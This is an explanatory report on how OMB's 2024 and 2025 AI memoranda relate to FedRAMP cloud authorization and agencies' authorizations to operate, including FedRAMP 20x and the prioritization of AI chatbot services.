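# OMB's 2024 and 2025 AI memoranda and FedRAMP cloud authorization

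## What do the AI memos govern, and what does FedRAMP authorize?

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, has issued memoranda under which each agency decides whether a given use of AI is acceptable. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses whether a given cloud service is secure enough for government data. Both bear on the agency's authorization to operate (ATO), a formal decision in which a senior official accepts the security risk of running an information system.

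Most AI that agencies buy runs as a cloud service, so a single purchase often falls under both the AI memos and FedRAMP. For example, a benefits agency might buy a tool that spots fraudulent claims and runs on the vendor's servers. The AI memos govern whether the agency may use the tool's flags to help decide whether to cut off someone's payments. FedRAMP covers whether the vendor's cloud keeps claimants' records safe. An agency official then has to decide whether to accept the remaining security risk and run the system. A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others, since a secure service can still flag the wrong people.

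### The four memos

OMB issued its AI memos in two pairs, each with one memo on using AI and one on buying it.

| Memo | Date | Subject | Executive order behind it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | 28 March 2024 | Use | 14110 (Biden) | Gave way to M-25-21 |
| M-24-18 | 24 September 2024 | Acquisition | 14110 (Biden) | Gave way to M-25-22 |
| M-25-21 | 3 April 2025 | Use | 14179 (Trump) | In force |
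| M-25-22 | 3 April 2025 | Acquisition | 14179 (Trump) | In force |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025. According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), the order directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The White House announced the resulting pair of memos as "revised," but legally they are replacements because they rescind the old pair, as Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* notes.

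Much of the content still carried over. The Federation of American Scientists finds similar elements in M-24-10 and M-25-21, though the later memo has a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for governance tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures, which fairly describes what both administrations wanted from these documents.

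### From rights and safety to high impact

Under the 2024 memos, two categories of AI needed extra safeguards: rights-impacting AI, because of its effect on people's rights, and safety-impacting AI, because of its effect on their safety. OMB merged them into a single category, high-impact AI, in M-25-21, whose full title is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

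1. a person's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
3. their ability to get critical services or resources from the government;
4. people's health and safety;
5. public safety or critical infrastructure;
6. strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked sensitive or classified.

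Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on the term "principal basis". An AI tool can be used in deciding on benefits without being high-impact, provided the decision does not rest mainly on its output. Human sign-off does not by itself exempt a use. Because the test applies to each use, the same software can be high-impact in one office and not in another.

OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, traffic control, pre-employment screening for federal jobs and detecting fraud in government services. The last of these would cover the benefits tool. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must tell the agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) in writing. The CAIO, who oversees the agency's compliance with the memo, can reopen the question at any time. For high-impact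 uses, agencies must follow minimum practices, such as testing and completing an impact assessment before deployment.

None of this applies to AI that is part of a national security system, a statutory category that broadly covers intelligence, weapons and military command systems. The exclusion depends on the system, not the agency, so the memo still covers an ordinary personnel system at the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from all the high-impact rules. Other policies govern AI in the excluded systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes the latest, a June 2026 presidential directive that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting frontier models from foreign adversaries.

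### Do the 2025 memos still stand?

M-25-21 and M-25-22 still appear to be in force. OMB has supplemented them since April 2025 without amending either. The main addition is M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which OMB issued on 11 December 2025 to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". OMB presents it as complementing M-25-22 and building on M-25-21.

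The memo covers contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. New solicitations must include terms on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also ask the vendor for, at a minimum, an acceptable use policy, summary documentation of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo has no provision on security authorization. It expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

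Two other agencies have since issued guidance, though neither can rescind an OMB memo. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, was sorting AI uses in hiring by how much risk management they need. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that OPM concluded that AI that supports applicant evaluation and quality control before a job offer likely falls outside the category that needs more scrutiny. If that category is high-impact AI, the reading is generous, because OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes both screening and hiring. OPM presumably relied on the "principal basis" test. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government and also houses FedRAMP, then wrote AI-specific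 acquisition rules that take effect on 19 October 2026.

### From FISMA to the ATO

In M-25-21, OMB defines the risks of AI use as those that affect the outcome of a decision or action, such as wrong or discriminatory output, or someone manipulating the model into misclassifying an input. An older body of law covers risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of training and input data, and the memo expressly excludes them.

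That law begins with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes each agency head responsible for the security of the agency's information and systems, including systems that contractors run on its behalf. OMB's Circular A-130, its general policy on managing federal information, requires an ATO for each information system. The agency rates the system low, moderate or high according to the harm that a breach or outage would do, selects security controls to match, and has someone assess them. An authorizing official, a senior person who can formally take responsibility for the risk, then reviews the evidence and grants or refuses the ATO. M-25-21 keeps this requirement for AI systems.

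The procedure is awkward for cloud services because the agency does not control the machines, and if forty agencies want the same product, each may end up assessing the same data center. The federal chief information officer created FedRAMP in December 2011 to let agencies share the work. Congress put the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 23 December 2022. According to FedRAMP's *Authority & Responsibility*, the newer law and policy "patched" FISMA and Circular A-130, which remain the foundation.

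According to FedRAMP's page on the provision, the Act directs OMB to specify which cloud products and services fall within the program and to require agencies to obtain a FedRAMP authorization for them. OMB did so on 25 July 2024 in M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*.

### When a cloud service needs FedRAMP authorization

Under M-24-15, FedRAMP covers cloud products and services that "create, collect, process, store, or maintain Federal information on behalf of a Federal agency". That includes rented computing infrastructure, platforms for building software, and finished applications that people use over the internet. It applies only to systems that handle unclassified information and are not national security systems, so FedRAMP stops at much the same boundary as the AI memos. Within this scope agencies must obtain and maintain a FedRAMP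 authorization, unless the service belongs to one of six excluded categories:

1. information systems that serve only one agency's operations and sit on cloud infrastructure or a cloud platform, if they are not a shared service or do not divide security duties between provider and customer (a "shared responsibility model");
2. social media and communications platforms, where the agency follows its own social media policies;
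3. search engines;
4. widely available services that give agencies information anyone can get commercially, without collecting any Federal information;
5. ancillary services that would put Federal information or systems at only negligible risk if an attacker broke into them, such as those that take in nothing but public data;
6. anything else that the FedRAMP Board, a group of federal technology leaders, excludes with the agreement of the federal chief information officer.

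FedRAMP's director can make exceptions to these exclusions with OMB's approval.

Only the agency can determine whether its case is in scope, and FedRAMP tells agencies to consider how they will use the service, not the service itself. The benefits tool is clearly in scope because it processes claimants' records for the agency. A general chatbot is harder to classify, since asking it about published exchange rates may fall within the fourth exclusion, but pasting in a draft contract probably does not. Under OMB's wording of the first exclusion, an AI model that an agency itself runs on rented infrastructure for its own staff can fall outside FedRAMP even though the infrastructure is in scope, but the system would still need an ATO.

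Like the two AI memos that OMB has withdrawn, M-24-15 dates from the Biden administration, but it remains in use. FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026 require agencies to keep their internal policies in line with it (FedRAMP, 2026). In November 2026, Will (2026) still cited it in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* as the memo that required FedRAMP to speed up.

OMB provides two main paths to a FedRAMP authorization. In the first, one or more agencies assess the service under FedRAMP's guidelines, and an agency official signs the authorization. In the second, FedRAMP assesses the service and its director signs the authorization. The second path suits a product that several agencies could be expected to use but none has sponsored.

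The shared word "authorization" has caused years of confusion. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that "far too many people" took a FedRAMP authorization to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules, which took effect on 4 July 2026, therefore call it a "certification", the term the U.S. Code uses to define a FedRAMP authorization. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the rules also replace the Low, Moderate and High levels with classes B, C and D, and add a transitional class A for providers working toward a higher class.

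### The presumption of adequacy

Sharing a security assessment saves no work if every agency redoes it. Congress therefore included a presumption of adequacy in the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, which requires agencies to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for use in their own ATO.

M-24-15 sets two conditions on the presumption that a FedRAMP security assessment is adequate. First, the presumption applies only at or below the level of the authorization. An agency can rely on a Moderate package for a moderate or low system, but for a high system it has to adjust the controls and do more work itself. Second, the provider must maintain the authorization by meeting FedRAMP's continuous monitoring requirements, the security checks that follow the first assessment. When a vendor builds an AI product on another company's authorized cloud, reviewers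 should also presume that the assessment of the underlying cloud is adequate.

The statute expressly limits the presumption in two ways. The presumption does not change an agency's duty to comply with FISMA, and it does not stop the agency's head from finding a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package. OMB gives the example of an agency that needs extra controls because of specific legal requirements on its use of the system. An agency may also conclude that a package is "wholly or substantially deficient" for its purposes, but it must then document why, and OMB requires it to inform FedRAMP.

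Since July 2026, FedRAMP has forbidden agencies to demand additional information from the provider of a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask a provider to clarify something in its package.

Congress requires agencies to presume that the assessment, meaning the evidence about the service's controls, is adequate, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. OMB's M-24-15 divides that judgment between FedRAMP's director, who decides how much risk is tolerable in a service that bears the FedRAMP name, and each agency's authorizing official, who decides how much is tolerable for the agency.

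### Why the agency still needs its own ATO

A FedRAMP authorization therefore does not replace the ATO. M-24-15 requires an agency's authorizing official to issue an authorization even when reusing FedRAMP materials, and FedRAMP's 2026 rules repeat the requirement. For the benefits agency, the vendor's cloud is one component of a larger system that also includes staff accounts, connections to the claims database and settings to configure. The agency must review the vendor's secure configuration guide, apply the relevant settings and send FedRAMP a copy of its ATO letter. Afterwards, it should read the vendor's regular security reports for changes that might affect the risk it accepted.

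FedRAMP also does not relieve an agency of its other duties, which OMB says include privacy and records management. The AI memos add more. FedRAMP's assessors examine confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they can approve the fraud tool's cloud service without checking how often the tool wrongly flags honest claimants.

The Act's provisions on agencies' and OMB's roles expire on 23 December 2027. MeriTalk reported in July 2026 that lawmakers were preparing to reauthorize the program and that Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia wanted to strengthen it in the process. If Congress does not act before these provisions expire, the presumption of adequacy would lose its statutory basis, and M-24-15, which cites the Act for the presumption, would need other legal support for it. Agencies would still have to issue an ATO for every AI system they run, because FISMA and Circular A-130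 do not depend on the Act.

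## Do the four memos mention or rely on FedRAMP?

None of the four AI memos names FedRAMP, even in a footnote or appendix, but they connect to it indirectly. M-24-10, M-25-21 and M-25-22 all refer to the authorization to operate (ATO), and an agency issuing an ATO for a cloud service generally needs a FedRAMP authorization under M-24-15. M-24-18 has no clause on the ATO, but it leaves in force the government's general cybersecurity policy, which includes FedRAMP.

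Only some of the clauses are binding. Requirements use "must" or "shall", often qualified by a phrase like "where practicable", while advice uses "should", "may" or "encouraged". The binding clauses apply only to agencies, so a vendor has to follow them only if the agency writes them into the contract.

### M-24-10: the ATO as a way to enforce AI safeguards

Section 2 of OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) leaves existing IT and cybersecurity policy in place and does not address problems that any software could have. It also limits the memo to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI". At the benefits agency, the memo would cover the fraud model and its flags but not the login page or the claims database, whereas an ATO covers all of them.

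Section 4(b)(iii), the memo's only paragraph devoted to cybersecurity, contains only advice. Agencies should adapt their authorization and continuous monitoring processes to AI, including by making more use of continuous authorizations, in which an official relies on a steady flow of monitoring data instead of repeating a full review every few years. OMB also encourages authorizing officials to prioritize generative AI and other emerging technologies in ATO reviews. It cites section 10.1(f) of Executive Order 14110, which also ordered a framework for prioritizing such products in FedRAMP. None of the four memos names FedRAMP, and this citation is the closest any of them comes. The advice covers only the agency's own reviews, so an agency could give a chatbot top priority and still have to wait for FedRAMP.

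The binding clauses concern rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices to such AI or stop using it, unless they had an extension or a waiver. To ensure compliance, officials "must use existing mechanisms wherever possible" under section 5(c), which gives the Authorization to Operate (ATO) process as an example. Section 5(c)(iv)(C) covers the independent evaluation, in which someone not directly involved in developing the system reviews its impact assessment and real-world test results. The agency must include this evaluation in "an applicable release or oversight process, such as the Authorization to Operate process". Because both clauses give the ATO process only as an example, an agency could have used another suitable process, such as an AI review board.

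Under Section 3(b)(ii)(U), the CAIO must also work with authorizing officials and others to set up controls that keep the agency from using noncompliant AI, and must help those officials evaluate ATOs "based on risks from the use of AI". An authorizing official would normally ask whether the fraud tool keeps claimants' records safe. Under these clauses, the official might also have to ask whether it flags honest claimants, which FedRAMP does not assess.

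Section 6 defines "risks from the use of AI" much as M-25-21 later did, including deliberate manipulation of the AI but leaving out data security. The definition covers the risk that a fraudster learns how to word a claim so that the tool misses it, while a hacker's theft of the claims database is a matter for the ATO and FedRAMP.

Similarly, FedRAMP's monitoring of the vendor's cloud would not meet OMB's requirements for monitoring AI, because it covers only security. Under section 5(c)(iv)(D), agencies must watch for degradation in the AI's functionality and for changes in its impact on rights and safety. They should also defend it from "AI-specific exploits", and OMB refers them to MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks, and a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Section 5(c)(iv)(E) also requires a human review at least once a year and after any significant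 modification, with new performance tests each time.

### M-24-18: security terms in AI contracts

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024) came out two months after M-24-15 set the new FedRAMP policy. It discusses the cloud several times. Its rules for generative AI cover AI provided as part of a cloud computing contract, and a footnote compares hosting an open-source model in-house with using "secure cloud environments with strict controls". These passages don't mention FedRAMP, though it would have been an obvious thing to include.

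The memo's scope probably explains why it omits FedRAMP. Section 2 states that the memo does not supersede general cybersecurity policies and is not meant to cover every issue with federal information systems. Under Section 3(a), agencies should generally treat buying AI as a type of IT purchase when they apply existing guidance, and a footnote gives Circular A-130 as an example. That existing guidance brings in the authorization to operate (ATO) and, for cloud services in scope, FedRAMP.

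Section 4(c)(v) deals with cybersecurity directly. It reminds agencies that they are responsible for complying with existing law and policy, then recommends contract terms that would help them understand how a vendor trained a model and whether the model is intact:

- **Training records.** Agencies may ask for training logs, including data sources, cleaning steps and settings, so that someone can reproduce or verify the training if necessary.
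- **Model integrity.** Where practicable, vendors should document the training procedure well enough to show that the model is authentic, where it came from and that it is secure. The trained model should also be available for the agency to examine.
- **Training on agency data.** The contract should set expectations for how the model will change when the vendor trains it on agency data. OMB singles out data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and data leakage.

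These terms concern the model itself, while FedRAMP assesses the cloud service around it. They were weak, though, because apart from the reminder about existing law, the section uses only "should" and "may", and the memo's schedule of requirements does not include it.

The incident clause, section 4(d)(v), was firmer. It required agencies to include a term on serious incidents and malfunctions in contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Under that term, the vendor had to have a process for identifying them and disclosing them to the agency within 72 hours of when it reasonably believed the incident had occurred, or in "a timely manner based on the severity of the incident". Each agency defined what counted as serious. OMB's examples include harm to rights or safety, the loss of a mission-critical system and loss of life.

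This duty added to existing reporting of security incidents and breaches of personal data. If an update made the fraud tool flag every claimant with a hyphenated surname, but no one broke in and no data leaked, a vendor might have nothing to report under its security obligations. It could still have had to tell the agency under section 4(d)(v). However, agencies had to include the term only "to the greatest extent practicable".

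M-24-18 had little time to take effect. Agencies' new and existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had to comply from 1 December 2024. For other AI, the memo applied to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, and to renewals and extensions after that date. OMB rescinded it eleven days later, on 3 April. The incident clause was therefore in force for about four months, and the advice on training records could have shaped very few contracts outside the two high-risk categories.

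### M-25-21: a separate decision on AI risk

In M-25-21, OMB kept the ATO requirement but stopped using the ATO to enforce the minimum practices. Section 3(b)(i) directs agencies to let trained, accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use. According to footnote 22, this process "is separate from, and does not supersede," the authorization process for information systems. The benefits agency therefore needs two signatures. The manager of the fraud program might sign for the risk of wrong flags, while the authorizing official signs for the security of the system.

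The independent review also moved. Under section 4(b)(ii), the reviewer's comments go into the AI impact assessment and then to the person accepting the AI risk. The memo does not direct agencies to put those comments through the ATO process, and the CAIO's list of duties no longer includes helping to evaluate ATOs. An agency may still combine the two reviews, and section 2(a) directs agencies to strive to use existing processes for AI governance whenever possible.

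Footnote 11 of the later memo repeats, almost word for word, M-24-10's advice to adapt authorization and monitoring to AI. Section 3(b)(iii) gave agencies 270 days, until 29 December 2025, to revisit their internal policies and update them where necessary, including cybersecurity policies on system authorizations, continuous monitoring and continuous authorizations for AI. M-24-10 only recommended this, so the later memo is stricter here, though an agency could comply by concluding that its policies needed no changes. The later memo drops the encouragement to prioritize generative AI in ATO reviews.

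For high-impact AI, section 4(b)(iii) requires testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to find adverse impacts on the "performance and security of AI functionality". The AI memo and FedRAMP both deal with security here. FedRAMP's monitoring data could help an agency spot a weakness in the vendor's cloud, but the agency would still have to check whether people were manipulating the fraud model.

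M-25-21 also exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the CAIO certifies them, and they meet other conditions. The exemption does not cover the ATO requirement. In M-24-15, OMB told FedRAMP to provide procedures for temporary authorizations of up to twelve months for cloud services that lack a full FedRAMP authorization. A pilot of a new cloud AI tool may therefore need the CAIO's certification for the AI and a temporary authorization for the cloud service.

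### M-25-22: from the ATO to FedRAMP

M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), has the clearest statement on the ATO. Under section 4(e)(i), an agency official must grant an ATO before the agency deploys any AI that the agency or a vendor acting for it runs as an information system. This applies whether or not the use is high-impact, so a meeting-summary tool needs an ATO just as the fraud tool does. The clause cites Circular A-130 and "other policies established pursuant to" FISMA.

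For the fraud tool, it leads to FedRAMP in four steps:

1. The vendor runs the tool on the agency's behalf, so section 4(e)(i) requires an ATO.
2. Section 2 requires the agency to comply with all other applicable OMB policies, which include M-24-15.
3. The tool is a cloud service that processes claimants' records, so M-24-15 requires a FedRAMP authorization. It also requires the agency to put FedRAMP's security requirements into the contract.
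4. The authorizing official reuses FedRAMP's assessment and decides whether to grant the ATO.

The second step is needed because M-24-15 implements the FedRAMP Authorization Act and does not clearly count as a policy "established pursuant to" FISMA. If the agency ran the same model in its own data center, the chain would end at the ATO.

The ATO clause comes under contract administration, the stage after the agency has picked a vendor. So an agency could award a contract and only then discover that the service has no FedRAMP authorization. It cannot always prevent this by making authorization a condition of award, because M-24-15 allows that condition only if there are enough authorized vendors for effective competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies.

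M-25-22, like M-24-18, excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The exclusion does not affect FedRAMP requirements, so a cloud-based word processor that stores agency documents still needs an ATO and, normally, a FedRAMP authorization.

Section 4(d)(iii) lists the terms that contracts must address, including privacy, compliance with M-25-21, and the agency's ability to monitor the AI's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter. The list has no equivalent of the 72-hour incident clause or M-24-18's terms on training records, though agencies may add both.

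One item on the list, section 4(d)(iii)(G), says agencies should consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to a service. M-24-18 was firmer, saying that agencies should require this notice. FedRAMP largely leaves such changes to vendors. Under M-24-15, OMB wants cloud providers to release changes at their own pace, generally without advance approval from FedRAMP or an authorizing official. Without a notice clause, an agency might not learn about a new AI feature, such as a chatbot in its case management software, until it appears.

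M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, 180 days after its date, and to later renewals and extensions. M-24-18 ended on 3 April, so solicitations issued between those dates fell under neither memo's contract rules. They were still subject to the ATO and FedRAMP requirements, which do not come from the AI memos.

### What changed between the two pairs

The main change is who must review AI risk before a system goes live. The 2024 approach made the minimum practices easy to enforce through the authorization to operate (ATO), because staff cannot lawfully run a system without one. It also risked asking security officials to judge questions outside their expertise. The 2025 approach gives those questions to people closer to the program, but a system could now get its ATO before its impact assessment is finished. The minimum practices are still mandatory for high-impact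 AI, and an agency must stop using AI that does not comply, but it needs a way other than the ATO to detect noncompliance.

The 2025 memos call for less information from vendors about incidents and how models were made. M-25-22 adds an explicit ATO clause, but Circular A-130 already required an ATO, so the clause mostly makes the requirement harder for procurement staff to miss.

M-24-10 and M-25-21, the two memos on agencies' use of AI, apply only to a system's AI functionality. All four memos leave general cybersecurity policy in force, so replacing the 2024 memos did not change whether a cloud AI service needs a FedRAMP authorization.

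| Memo | Clause | Binding or advisory | Route to FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | 2: general cybersecurity policy stays in force | Binding | Through M-24-15, once issued |
| M-24-10 | 3(b)(ii)(U): CAIO helps evaluate ATOs for AI risk | Binding | Through the ATO |
| M-24-10 | 4(b)(iii): adapt authorization and monitoring to AI; put generative AI first | Advisory | Through the ATO |
| M-24-10 | 5(c): enforce minimum practices through existing mechanisms | Binding "wherever possible" | Through the ATO, if the agency uses it |
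| M-24-10 | 5(c)(iv)(C): include independent evaluation in a release or oversight process | Binding | Through the ATO, if the agency uses it |
| M-24-10 | 5(c)(iv)(D): monitor the AI and defend it from exploits | Monitoring binding; defense advisory | None |
| M-24-18 | 2: general cybersecurity policy stays in force | Binding | Through M-24-15 |
| M-24-18 | 4(c)(v): contract terms on training records and model integrity | Advisory | None |
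| M-24-18 | 4(d)(v): vendors report serious AI incidents within 72 hours or in a timely manner | Binding "to the greatest extent practicable" | None |
| M-25-21 | Footnote 11: adapt authorization and monitoring to AI | Advisory | Through the ATO |
| M-25-21 | 3(b)(iii): revisit authorization and monitoring policies within 270 days | Binding | Through the ATO |
| M-25-21 | Footnote 22: AI risk acceptance is separate from the ATO | Clarifies other duties | Through the ATO, which remains necessary |
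| M-25-21 | Footnote 29: keep following Circular A-130's ATO rules | Binding | Through the ATO |
| M-25-21 | 4(b)(iii): monitor performance and security of AI functionality | Binding "where feasible" | None |
| M-25-22 | 2: comply with other applicable OMB policies | Binding | Through M-24-15 |
| M-25-22 | 4(d)(iii)(E): contract terms for regular monitoring | Binding | None |
| M-25-22 | 4(d)(iii)(G): vendors give notice of new AI features | Advisory | None |
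| M-25-22 | 4(e)(i): ATO before deployment | Binding | Through the ATO, then M-24-15 |

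## How did FedRAMP move AI services up its queue?

FedRAMP has given AI services priority twice. In 2024, under an executive order from President Biden, it offered a few generative AI products an earlier start on its usual process. In 2025, it prioritized chatbots at the request of the government's chief information officers and paired this with a new, faster kind of assessment. Neither effort came from OMB's AI memos.

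### Who ordered the 2024 framework?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 10.1(f)(ii) gave the head of GSA 90 days to issue a framework for prioritizing "critical and emerging technologies" in FedRAMP, starting with generative AI. The framework had to apply for at least two years.

FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) cites the executive order as its basis, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Finalizes Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* also attributes the framework to the order. Some commentary mistakenly credits M-24-10. The law firm Covington (2024) wrote that FedRAMP released the framework in connection with a "directive" in that memo, but FedRAMP published the draft on 26 January 2024, two months before OMB issued M-24-10. The mistake is easy to make because M-24-10 cites the same paragraph of the order,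 though only for its advice on agencies' own ATO reviews.

### The Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework

GSA released the final framework on 27 June 2024, after receiving more than 200 comments on the draft. According to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), it covered four kinds of product:

- chat interfaces;
- tools that write and debug code;
- image generators that work from written prompts;
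- general-purpose application programming interfaces (APIs), which let an agency build any of these abilities into its own software.

The benefits agency's fraud tool would probably not have qualified, since it scores claims and doesn't generate anything.

To apply, a provider filled in one form about the product and another about demand for it. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) set a minimum demand score of three points, which a provider could earn in three ways:

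| Type of demand | Points each | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal customer | 1 | At least one required, no maximum |
| Indirect customer, meaning a FedRAMP-authorized cloud service that uses the product | 0.5 | Four |
| Potential customer, such as an agency that has asked for bids | 0.25 | Eight |

A provider with one current agency customer, two indirect customers and four potential ones would score three. An agency counted as a current customer if it was willing to work with the provider on an authorization, so a provider could qualify without having sold anything to the government.

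Covington reported three priority places in each of the four categories, which matches GSA's estimate of up to twelve services, though GSA could add places if agencies wanted more. If too many products qualified, those with the most demand would get the places. Once three products in a category were authorized, later ones would go back to the ordinary queue, according to *Summer Heat Ramping Up* (Bourne and Alvarado, 2024).

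A prioritized product started the normal FedRAMP process earlier. Bourne and Alvarado describe this as "cutting the line" without speeding up the authorization itself. Priority applied only to FedRAMP's own work, so an agency sponsoring a product could still leave it until last.

In the final version of the framework, FedRAMP asked for model cards, standard documents in which a developer describes a model's intended uses and limitations, instead of evaluating products on set benchmarks as it had first planned. Providers also couldn't use government data for general AI training unless the agency opted in. Neither condition required FedRAMP to judge whether the AI works.

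President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and FedRAMP took down the framework's page eight days later. The framework had lasted seven months. Its removal probably made little immediate difference to agencies, because they could already get AI through cloud companies with FedRAMP authorizations. For example, OpenAI's models were available through Microsoft, and Anthropic was working with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* (2025). But without the framework, an AI company that wanted its own authorization had to wait like any other cloud provider.

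### FedRAMP 20x and automated validation

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a new way of assessing any cloud service, with or without AI. Part of the idea predates the Trump administration. M-24-15 had given GSA 18 months to start receiving security evidence in machine-readable form where possible. FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation* gives the deadline as 25 January 2026.

Under the older route, Rev5, a provider describes its security controls in writing, an independent assessor checks them, and an agency usually sponsors the application. Under 20x, FedRAMP sets Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes a secure service should achieve, and the provider has to show that it meets them, using automated checks where possible.

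Suppose the provider has to show that its administrators can't log in with a password alone. Under Rev5, it might write a paragraph about its login policy, and the assessor might test a sample of accounts. Under 20x, it could write a script that examines every administrator's account and reports a failure if any lacks a second login step. The assessor would then check that the script tests the right thing, and FedRAMP would review the results. The provider can rerun the script every day, while the paragraph about its policy may be out of date within a month.

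FedRAMP first tried this at the Low level, in a Phase One pilot that accepted submissions from 30 May to 19 August 2025. Twenty-six providers took part. According to FedRAMP (2025), that was more services than the Joint Authorization Board, which formerly granted some FedRAMP authorizations, had processed in its last four years. But providers only had to make an "initial attempt" at automating the checks, so the comparison overstates the gain.

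Phase Two tested the Moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) limited it to providers that had passed Phase One, AI services with priority, and a few products it considered critical, such as tools for managing compliance. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first authorizations on 6 March.

Providers no longer need an agency sponsor under 20x. This probably matters as much to young AI companies as the automation does, because it can be difficult to find an agency willing to do the work of sponsoring them.

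### The 2025 priority for conversational AI

On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, "urgently requested" that FedRAMP prioritize AI chatbots. The FedRAMP Board also recommended this, and FedRAMP (2025) put the criteria into effect on 18 August. They cover "conversational AI engines designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers". To qualify, a service must meet all five criteria:

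1. It has enterprise features: single sign-on, automated creation and removal of user accounts (SCIM provisioning), access rights based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
2. It keeps customers' data separate and protected. Model information from training on a customer's data can't leave that customer's environment without permission.
3. At least five of the 24 large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the CIO Council specifically recommends it.
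4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.
5. The provider can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

This was narrower than the 2024 framework. It had no category for image generators or coding tools, and its demand test favored companies that agencies already knew. The fraud tool would again not have received priority, although its vendor could later apply for 20x in the ordinary way.

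Providers with priority followed a process much like Phase One, but they had no submission deadline and got extra help from FedRAMP before they applied. FedRAMP and its Board also promised support after authorization "to encourage adoption".

Neither FedRAMP's criteria page nor GSA's announcement cites M-25-21 or M-25-22. FedRAMP gives the two recommendations as its reasons and says the FedRAMP Authorization Act requires it to explain its criteria. GSA (2025) also cites the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, as does GSA's *AI in action* (2025). Prioritizing AI services fits the memos' aim of faster AI adoption, but that isn't evidence that the memos caused FedRAMP to do it.

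OMB was still involved. GSA said that FedRAMP would work with OMB and the CIO Council to help qualified providers. OMB's Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said the council was drawing up a "top-tier list of services" that agencies most wanted, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

### Which AI services got through?

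The first AI services took longer to authorize than GSA's deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, indicated in August 2025, when he said 20x cut authorization "from months to a few weeks".

| Service | Received AI priority | First authorization | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 2 September 2025 | 9 January 2026, presumably Low | Pilot Class C (Moderate) |
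| Gemini for Government (Google) | Presumably after 19 November 2025 | 21 January 2026, Low | Pilot Class B (Low) |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | By 19 November 2025 | 1 February 2026, Low | Full Class C (Moderate) |

FedRAMP had expected ChatGPT to finish by early November 2025 but dates its certification to 9 January 2026, about four months after it received priority. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November probably explains some of the delay. OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate authorization on 27 April, nearly eight months after ChatGPT received priority. This authorization made the service easier to use in moderate systems. The authorized version has fewer features than the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists only the basic chat mode for the web version.

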